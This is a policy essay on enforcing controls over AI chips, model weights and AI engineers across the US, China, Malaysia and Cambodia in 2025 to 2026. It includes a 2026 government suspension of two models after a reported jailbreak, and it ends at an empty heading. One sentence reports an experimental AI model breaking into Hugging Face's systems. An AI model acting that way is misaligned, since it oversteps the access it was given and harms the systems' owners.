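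The change was smaller than it looked, because BIS still presumes a violation and threatens prison in the guidance. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that the guidance amounts to a ban for Americans and foreigners alike. But the new wording leaves BIS freer to ignore a breach, since warning of a risk does not commit the agency to punishing everyone who takes it.

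Malaysia soon showed how the warning could work. On 19 May a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. The White House's AI adviser drew attention to the plan, and within a day or so the deputy minister's office withdrew her remarks. The trade ministry described the project as a private one. Washington had needed no intelligence to find this purchase because the buyer had announced it, so the episode gave other buyers a reason to disclose less.

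China's commerce ministry then warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped to, might break Chinese law. A company that does business in both countries could face a penalty whether or not it complied with them.

No foreign buyer appears to have faced an American penalty for using an Ascend chip. That is weak evidence that the warning worked, because Huawei had few chips to sell. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for customers in China. Foreign buyers gave up little by not buying Ascend chips, much as Hungary gave up little by not buying German arms after 1947.

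### What Malaysia and Cambodia promised

On 26 October 2025 the United States signed trade agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia that put some of this pressure into treaty language. The texts are available in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia*.

| Subject | Malaysia | Cambodia |
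|---|---|---|
| American export controls | "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | Align with relevant controls "on a case-by-case basis", when Washington asks |
| Replacing American sellers | Ensure that companies do not "backfill or undermine" the controls | The same |
| American limits on imports from third countries | Adopt a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect", or agree a timetable | Adopt "similar measures" that respect Cambodia's sovereign interests |
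| Nuclear purchases | No reactors, fuel rods or enriched uranium from "certain countries" | No such article |
| Who judges a breach | Each party for itself | Each party for itself |
| Notice to leave | 180 days | Six months |

Backfilling means selling a customer what American companies may not sell. The clause therefore restricts Malaysian and Cambodian sellers, as do most of the promises on export controls. Only the nuclear article plainly restricts where a country may buy. It does not name the forbidden countries, and Malaysia may still buy from them if nobody else offers "comparable terms and conditions", so a forbidden supplier could qualify by offering a low enough price.

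No article in either agreement mentions Chinese AI chips. A promise to align with all American export controls could arguably cover them, because the prohibition behind the Ascend guidance is one of those controls. It is unclear whether controls "in force" include those Washington adopts after signing, such as the November 2026 rule on rented chips.

The article on imports could reach further, because it could require Malaysia to adopt an equivalent measure if the United States banned a Chinese product for security reasons. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, denies that this would force the country to follow American sanctions, and says the two governments would have to talk first. The text partly supports that reading, since it refers to a "shared" concern and lets the parties agree on a timetable, but it also says Malaysia "shall" act once Washington has notified it.

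Neither agreement provides a tribunal for disputes. A party that believes the other has breached the agreement may act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The Malaysian agreement also leaves both sides free to impose tariffs for security or other reasons. Both agreements let the United States reward cooperation by taking a partner's conduct into account when it applies its export controls. A government that wants Nvidia chips could find that clause more persuasive than the one on breaches.

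The Malaysian agreement is not in force. It was to take effect 60 days after the two governments notified each other in writing that they had completed their legal procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs on which the agreement was based. On 15 March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called it "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). Four days later The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reported that its status was less clear because Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington. It was still unratified in June, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026), and an economist cited in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* said the same in November.

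Malaysia still wants the benefits. The United States had promised to hold its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19%, but in November 2026 it proposed new tariffs of 18% to 25% on top of the 10% already in force. Johari insists that the total must not exceed 19%. In Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026), he argues that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having been among the first to sign. The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* reports that he was speaking at an event for Chinese carmaker BYD's local assembly plant.

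Cambodia's position is less certain because its agreement may be signed but not yet in force. The agreement takes effect when the second government gives notice that its procedures are complete. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia, U.S. Discuss Trade and Investment Cooperation* (2026) reports that in July Deputy Prime Minister Sun Chanthol described the agreement as concluded. Days later he said he expected Washington to honour its 19% ceiling, according to MGR Online's *เขมรดีใจออกนอกหน้าสหรัฐฯ เก็บภาษีนำเข้า 10% คุยต่ำกว่าไทย-เวียดนาม*. Neither statement establishes that the two governments have exchanged notices.

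### China tells its own companies not to buy

China has imposed a similar restriction on itself. In 2022 it told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027 and report progress every quarter, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from the American memory-chip maker Micron.

The regulator turned to AI chips in the summer of 2025, when it questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. Officials also discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the *Financial Times* reported. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips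 they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on projects further along case by case.

A government can police such a rule much more easily at home. Chinese officials approve the projects, pay for some of them, run the customs service and can enter the buildings. They can also punish a manager without publishing their evidence or persuading an ally. Both parts of the deterrence condition, detection and response, are likely when the buyer depends on the enforcer for money.

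Private companies are harder to restrain. They want Nvidia's chips because their engineers already use its software, and some can rent the chips abroad, where Chinese customs officers cannot detect it. Beijing also has reasons to make exceptions, since a strict ban could slow the companies it hopes will catch up with American ones. Beijing set the rule itself, so it can relax it at any time without breaking a promise. Other governments therefore cannot rely on the rule, even if Chinese officials enforce it perfectly.

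### Jets, tariffs and chips as threats

Tariffs have a poor record of getting states to change suppliers. *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that American calls for Vietnam to rely less on Chinese electronic components have had little effect, and that Vietnam's imports from China have reached a record. One difficulty is that Washington also uses tariffs for many other purposes. Malaysia faces them over forced labour and excess factory capacity, whatever it does about Chinese technology. A penalty that a country faces whether or not it buys cannot deter it from buying, and false accusations weaken deterrence for the same reason.

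The Supreme Court's decision made this worse by removing the reward that Malaysia and Cambodia had received for signing. In Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit*, Ajay Srivastava of the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, asks why governments would maintain "politically costly concessions" when they face the same tariffs without a deal. Washington has since found other legal grounds for tariffs and has tied some of the new tariffs to earlier promises. For example, it proposed a 15% tariff on Japan that could rise to 20% if Japan fell short of its commitments.

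Withholding chips is a more precise threat, because the United States can apply it to one company without going to court or disrupting the rest of the trade relationship. It also harms the United States less than withholding intelligence, though the lost sales matter to Nvidia. The threat in the Ascend guidance, to cut off a company's access to American exports in general, is harsher but works only on companies that need those exports.

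This supports the idea that a promise not to buy is easier to enforce when the enforcer supplies the alternative. The buyer risks losing that supply, and the supplier can partly monitor the buyer through deliveries, repairs and software updates. Washington is in this position with AI chips but was not in telecoms, where no American company sold a full range of 5G radio equipment and the main alternatives came from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. Under its agreement with Washington, Malaysia listed plans to buy semiconductors, aerospace components and data-centre equipment worth an estimated $150 billion, according to MITI.

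The advantage shrinks as the chips arrive, because the supplier can withhold only what it hasn't yet delivered. As an invented example, suppose a buyer expects five annual deliveries worth 40 each and would gain 30 by secretly adding a rival's system. If the supplier has a 50% chance of noticing and a 50% chance of then stopping deliveries, the expected penalty is a quarter of the value still undelivered. That is 50 before the first delivery, but only 20 after the third, which is less than the buyer would gain.

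| Deliveries already made | Value still to come | Expected penalty | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 30 |

From the third delivery onwards, the buyer gains by cheating unless it expects to need another generation of chips. It usually does, because AI chips age quickly. The threat to withhold future chips therefore remains effective for as long as the supplier's next chip is clearly better than the rival's.

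A buyer can also openly use both Chinese and American equipment. The UAE keeps Huawei equipment in its phone networks and Nvidia chips in its AI data centres, and Saudi Arabia has a Huawei cloud centre in Riyadh as well as Humain's American chips. Using both kinds of chip for the same work is harder because engineers have to adapt their programs to each, but a government could train models on Nvidia's chips and run routine services on Huawei's. An American supplier that monitors only its own machines would learn nothing about Huawei's.

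Buyers are less likely to switch entirely to China while Huawei makes so few chips, but they can still benefit from threatening to. American officials who fear losing a customer to China have a reason to approve that customer's next licence, even after signs of a breach, and the buyer knows this. Britain had a similar reason in 1962, when it agreed to Finland's request for missiles partly because a refusal might have pushed the Finns towards Moscow.

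## 2025 to 2026: controls on model weights

Supplying model weights gives a supplier less lasting influence over a customer than supplying AI chips, because the customer gets the whole product at once and can copy it, while a chip customer will want the next shipment. The United States wrote its first export control on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 it instead used an unpublished letter to shut off two models, and in October China proposed its own controls.

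### A copy or a connection

An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. A closed model stays on servers that its developer owns or rents, so customers use it without receiving the weights. They send requests and get answers over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

Once a model's weights are on someone else's computer, the developer can't delete them, whereas it can close a customer's account in minutes. The weights are also easy to copy. A model with two trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), stored at 8 bits each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Customs officers can't recognise a drive holding a stolen model by sight, as they can a crate of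 servers.

Running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

### The weights clause of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS argued that controlling smaller models would be pointless because their weights were already stored around the world. For larger models, it worried that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model and that further copying would be hard to stop.

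Under the rule, officials would by default refuse permission for most of the world and grant it for 18 allies. Companies based in the allied countries could also store weights in most other countries, if the facility met BIS's security standards. The rule also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. A Malaysian developer that trained its own model on Nvidia chips could therefore have needed American permission to send it to Indonesia.

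BIS did not restrict online access. It wanted foreigners to keep using the best American models through APIs while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

It also exempted published weights. No open model was then known to have passed 10²⁶ operations, and BIS judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for now. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule would not inhibit publication "in any way". A company that could not get a licence to send its model's weights to a foreign customer could therefore have lawfully published them instead. American developers of closed models had little commercial reason to do that, but several Chinese companies routinely publish the weights of their best models.

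The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal it. The control on a closed model would have lapsed once an open model overtook it.

Enforcement would have depended heavily on the exporters. A developer could decide for itself whether its model was exempt. BIS told cloud companies to be suspicious if the American subsidiary of a foreign firm hired them to train a very large model, because the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent. A cloud company could notice such a training job, but it would have had trouble detecting an employee copying the weights onto a drive.

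None of this was tested, because the Trump administration gave up enforcement in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (Mondaq, *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, 2025). But the text stayed in the regulations, and the government's online edition still included the exception for weights in August 2026 (eCFR, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*). According to National Law Review, officials could have started enforcing the clause again without notice. BIS repealed it in November 2026, in the same rule that restricted renting chips.

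Washington had introduced one small control on weights in the meantime. When it allowed sales of H200-class chips to China in January 2026, it required cloud companies receiving the chips to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

### The letter of 12 June

In June 2026 the government restricted online access to models, which the 2025 rule had deliberately left free. Early that month Trump had signed an order for a voluntary scheme under which developers could show new models to the government before release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the American company Anthropic showed officials its latest model early and worked with them on the model's risks.

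Anthropic then released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A few days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running. That evening, Amazon's cloud business, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026).

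The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It conceded that somebody would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders had only the company's account.

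A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and mentioned no change for Fable, according to Fortune (2026). A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, although it no longer needed a licence.

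In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, according to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to keep these promises or if circumstances changed.

The legal basis is uncertain because the government never published it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. National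 Law Review cites reports that the June letter also invoked controls on exports to military intelligence users. Both powers seem much better suited to restricting a suspicious buyer than the entire foreign public, and Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

It was also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export law deals with an identifiable item passing from one party to another. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer, but the model itself is not transferred. Anthropic objected but complied, which left the question unresolved. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

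### Why the shutdown worked

The Commerce Department could stop the use of both models within hours because customers had only remote access to them. Every request went through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, and Anthropic, as an American company, faced US penalties if it disobeyed. Compliance was easy to check, since any customer could try to log in. As with helium in 1938, the US government had to monitor only a domestic supplier.

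The order was easy to enforce partly because it was crude. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including its American customers. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to establish the nationality of each user, including people working inside American firms, and a foreigner could have lied or borrowed a colleague's account. A ban aimed only at Chinese users would do less damage in the United States but be far easier to evade.

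It also alarmed governments Washington was not trying to restrain. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would hurt both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies selling it. According to National Law Review, OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers.

On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an alternative that ranked above Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot had clearly been developing the model well before the June letter, so the shutdown did not prompt its development. But the shutdown gave foreign companies a reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, much as the refusal of a Cray helped India's PARAM win support.

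### China's draft catalogue

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI models to the list of technologies that need approval before export. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of the 40 technologies in the draft relate to AI. These include chip designs, computing clusters, core technology from models trained on important Chinese data, and AI agents for sensitive settings such as defence.

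The draft also sets technical thresholds for models: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten best on relevant leaderboards. These can give different answers for the same model. Many large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the fragment of text they process at one step. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes

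6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is a tenth of the compute threshold, although the model meets the one for size. It would need approval if meeting any one test were enough, and would not if a model had to meet them all.

The thresholds also differ in how easily an enforcer can check them. Anyone who has the model file can count its parameters. Only the developer knows for certain how much compute it used, although outsiders can estimate it. Rank is public, but it depends on what competitors release, and a new model has no rank until someone tests it. A developer unsure of its model's likely rank would not know before release whether it needed permission.

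China's draft rule would leave access through APIs, websites and apps unrestricted, as the American Diffusion Rule did, but it treats open models differently. According to a Developers Digest analysis cited by Shivam, weights already public would be exempt, but the draft could cover future releases. A commerce ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance for open-source technology once a developer files the paperwork. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute said it was unclear what this would mean in practice. The rule would amount to a register of releases if officials clear every filing, but if they can delay or refuse, Beijing could block new releases of models that much of the world now downloads freely, though it could not withdraw copies already downloaded.

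| | US Diffusion Rule | Commerce letter | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | 12 June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Models covered | Closed models above 10²⁶ operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models meeting thresholds for compute, size and rank, and core technology from models trained on important Chinese data |
| Published weights | Exempt | Neither model was open | Existing ones exempt; quick clearance promised for new ones |
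| Online access | Left free | Forbidden to all foreign nationals | Left free |
| Outcome | Repealed, never enforced | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 | Consultation closed on 15 November 2026 |

It is unclear whether the ministries have adopted a final version since the consultation closed.

### American measures against Chinese models

Washington's other difficulty is that Americans want the Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In October 2026 the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends customers' requests to many models, were Chinese. Their share of the whole market is probably smaller, since OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whichever model is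 cheapest.

The pre-release reviews that Trump ordered in June do not help control open model weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the scheme covers closed models whose developers volunteer them, and that its text says it does not restrict open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models. Even if they did, a Chinese developer would have little reason to volunteer.

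The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* relays an Axios report that officials considered stronger measures, such as putting Chinese AI companies on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for them. The Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a later *New York Times* report that the White House preferred to ban particular models. In November 2026 Reuters reported a milder idea, making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. By then the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

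These measures would affect different groups. A sanctions list can stop an American firm from paying Moonshot, but downloading free model weights involves no payment. Liability for hosts would be easier to enforce because a few large cloud companies serve many customers. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that too much legal risk for those companies would drive startups to "sketchier providers". Disclosure depends on companies being honest about software that outsiders can't see running on their servers, though prosecutors could bring charges over a false statement.

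Procurement rules should be the easiest to enforce, since the government is the buyer. Yet Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

Deciding which models count as Chinese would be even harder. Developers constantly retrain and rename open models, and roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are based on Qwen, according to National Law Review. The 1947 ban on arms of German design raised a similar problem, but an inspector could compare a gun with the German drawings. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

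A government that funds a developer can insist on knowing whether the developer's model uses components trained by others. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver from its national AI programme because the company had relied on such components. Other national projects have accepted this dependence. The UAE built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its main regional model to a Qwen base.

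Many developers oppose restrictions. In July 2026 the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote that cutting off foreign models would raise American startups' costs while their competitors abroad kept access. A survey of founders in Y Combinator's network had found that nearly half of respondents used open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter, which argued that open models spread the gains from AI more widely and may make it safer. Schnapper-Casteras, also a venture investor, cites a case in which an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had blocked the work.

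Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and Microsoft sells access to the models. OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models, but the *New York Times* reported that it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones, which undercut their prices. These interests are a reason to discount both sides' predictions of disaster, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

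### Distillation

Keeping a model's weights on a server does not fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the original weights. Companies also do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model.

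A supplier might not notice a rival collecting its model's answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival collects 10 million answers averaging 2,000 tokens each. Those 20 billion tokens would cost $500,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. If the rival spreads the work over 10,000 accounts for a month, each account sends about 33 questions a day, no more than a busy engineer might. To detect this, the supplier would have to notice that the accounts share payment details, internet addresses or a pattern of questions.

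The rival still needs chips to train a capable model of its own before distillation, because twenty billion tokens is less than 0.1% of the 30 trillion in the earlier example.

American officials say Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in April 2026 of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department took the complaint to other governments. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could sanction companies found guilty of theft through distillation.

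Those are accusations rather than findings. An American developer's account records could show who asked what and when, and would be strong evidence if the developer let somebody independent examine them. Resemblance between two models is much weaker evidence, because both may have learned from the same public text, which now includes a great deal of AI output. Even clear records might lead only to a reseller with false papers, and investigators would still have to show which company got the answers.

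Distillation is not always theft. Schnapper-Casteras argues that it depends on how a company got access to the model and what it did with the answers. Prosecutors can recognise the use of fraudulent accounts as a crime, but a company that paid for its answers and broke the supplier's terms of service may face only a contract dispute.

### What the gap is worth

In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to keep measuring the difference between open and closed models, and to compare its evidence with set thresholds before changing its approach to open weights. Evaluators often express that difference as the time since the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are now.

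National Law Review cites two estimates from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the center put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In July it judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model about six months older. Two models are too few to show that the gap is closing, and overall estimates don't show large differences between skills. Kimi K3 did well at coding but, according to The Decoder, trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

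The lag between closed and open models limits what a state can gain by stealing weights. If open models take eight months to match a new closed model, a spy who steals it two months after release gains about six months' use of it before an equally good open model is available. Denying a state the weights therefore delays its access to that level of capability by at most eight months. The Diffusion Rule would have stopped requiring a licence for the model at about the same time, because it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. This calculation excludes models that companies have finished but not released, which would be worth more to a thief.

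A delay of a few months can matter in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that was good at finding software flaws, so that they could use it for defence. The delay is long enough if they fix the flaws before an equally good open model appears, but if repairs take a year, attackers will get such a model while much of the software is still vulnerable. Keeping a military rival six months behind might be useful for as long as the gap lasts. The same was true for CoCom, although it was trying to preserve a lead of years.

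Governments are responsible for very little of this delay. The United States had never enforced its export control on weights, but the gap still existed in 2026 because American companies kept their best models closed for commercial reasons. The chip controls may have widened it, and distillation may have narrowed it. A licence requirement would add little while companies want to keep their weights anyway. The security standards in the 2025 rule might have added more, because they addressed theft, which can happen even when a company wants to keep its weights secret.

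## 2022 to 2026: controls on AI engineers and researchers

A developer can keep a model's weights on a guarded server, but its engineers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several governments have therefore tried to restrict the engineers. Most of these governments use domestic law or informal pressure, so their measures resemble export controls more than sourcing restrictions. The closest precedent for a state promising not to hire is still Finland's 1947 ban on employing German technicians.

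### Leaving, entering, hiring and teaching

A government can restrict leaving its country, entering it, working for a foreign employer, or teaching foreign students. These restrictions differ mainly in who can see a breach.

| Restriction | Who can observe a breach | Who can punish it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a country | The home state, at its border | The home state, while the person, family or property is there | People already abroad, and remote work |
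| Entering a country | The host state, from visa records | The host state, by refusal or deportation | Applicants who hide an affiliation |
| Working for a foreign employer | Mainly the employer and its government | The home state, if the worker comes back or values its citizenship | False names and front companies |
| Teaching foreign students | The state where the teaching happens | The same state, through the university | Private tuition and published papers |

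Hiring is the hardest to police, because the best evidence is in another country whose government may have wanted the engineer to come.

American controls on teaching depend on the technology involved. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, explains that disclosing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, even in conversation. Permanent residents and fundamental research are exempt, so the controls do not affect most university teaching of AI. The UN bans on specialised teaching for North Koreans are much broader because they cover whole subjects.

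### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The US rule of 7 October 2022 restricted American people as well as American goods. It required any "US person" to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at a factory in China, even if none of the equipment was American. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and American companies. Support meant shipping, transferring or servicing items, or helping others do so. The rule covered factories making advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer.

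Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American toolmakers were withdrawing staff from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. The newspaper also counted at least 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

One of those executives was Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. AMEC's 2024 annual report listed his nationality as Chinese, and he was still running the company. A rule based on citizenship is weak against someone willing to give it up. The Finnish treaty avoided this problem by also covering former German nationals.

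In October 2023 BIS exempted Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so the rule now mainly affects Americans employed by Chinese firms. Senior executives are easy to find in these firms' public filings, but junior engineers are much harder to find. It is hard to say how much the loss of American staff slowed Chinese factories, because the same rule also cut off their access to equipment.

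### Recruiters in Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan can search Chinese companies' recruiting offices only on its own territory. These companies need permission to operate in Taiwan, so investigators look for unapproved offices. In April 2022 an official told Reuters that Taiwan was investigating about 100 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers and other technology workers, and had prosecuted seven since the start of 2021. The maximum sentence for running an unapproved office was then one year.

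The following month, Taiwan's legislature raised it to three years and set a maximum prison term of 12 years for stealing key technologies for a foreign power. The legislature also required people doing sensitive work with government funding to get approval before travelling to China. Recruiters adapted by disguising who they worked for. In March 2025 investigators said that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, had used a company registered in Samoa to hire in Taiwan.

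Some of the best-known trade-secret cases ended in acquittals or short sentences. In 2020 a Taiwanese court sentenced three engineers to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison over trade secrets from the American firm Micron that were meant for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company. After Micron settled with the Taiwanese company involved, an appeal court acquitted one engineer and cut the other two sentences to a year or less. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

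Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, a rival chipmaker. In 2015, after he had spent years at Samsung, Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working there until the end of that year. In 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, which was making 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

South Korean courts have been harsher. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten people over a later generation of the technology. They alleged that one had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which security software that monitors downloads and photographs would not detect.

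Korean police had also found that the law on leaks did not clearly cover a recruiter who moved engineers but no documents, so in one case they used a law on unregistered employment agencies instead. A revised law of July 2025 covers people who arrange such leaks and raises the maximum fine from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won. But it can be enforced only against people who are in South Korea or return there, and it does not stop CXMT from using whatever it has already learned.

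### ASML's former engineers

The most serious reports of this kind concern extreme ultraviolet lithography, the chip-printing method in which ASML has its monopoly. ASML has never had permission to ship one of these machines to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

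According to Reuters, recruiters sought recently retired engineers of Chinese origin and offered signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Some recruits worked under false names and had matching identity cards. The account relies on unnamed sources, and a prototype is far from a reliable machine. But if the account is right, China has partly circumvented an otherwise effective ban on goods by recruiting engineers.

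Aliases would defeat most of a rival's methods for finding such workers. ASML's staff sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how far the company can track them after they leave, and a Dutch court would need evidence from inside a secret Chinese laboratory. Dutch courts can punish people within their reach, and in July 2025 one sentenced a Russian former ASML engineer to three years in prison for sending chip technology to Russia.

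### China's travel approvals

China also worries about losing AI talent. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Beijing has not confirmed the report. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, notes that academics and managers at state-owned companies had faced such rules for years, but that applying them to private firms was new. It is unclear from the report whether officials chose people by seniority or role.

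The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking researchers to hand over their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets. This acts as an exit ban without a judge's review. Researchers have to ask for their passports back before travelling abroad, so an employer can easily detect travel plans in a small group. Detection will be harder if the rule spreads to several thousand researchers.

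In late September officials extended the travel approvals to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. The industry ministry did not respond to questions. Keeping a traveller's family behind gives the traveller a strong reason to return and lets the state threaten the family if the traveller stays away.

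A published regulation that took effect on 15 September is narrower. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that this kind of ban has no fixed time limit. Officials must normally give written reasons, but can withhold them if giving notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

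Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the article as requiring an actual violation, so officials may not use it against people solely because of their job or employer. The reported travel approvals appear to restrict people on that basis alone, so they must rest on some other authority or on informal pressure. Hamamoto had found no reported use of the new power by 6 November.

Separate Chinese rules on overseas investment have been in force since July. Washinmura's *Following Manus Controversy, China Issues New Strict Regulations on Outbound Investment* (2026) reports that they also cover sending staff to work abroad, as well as technical guidance and training.

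### Manus

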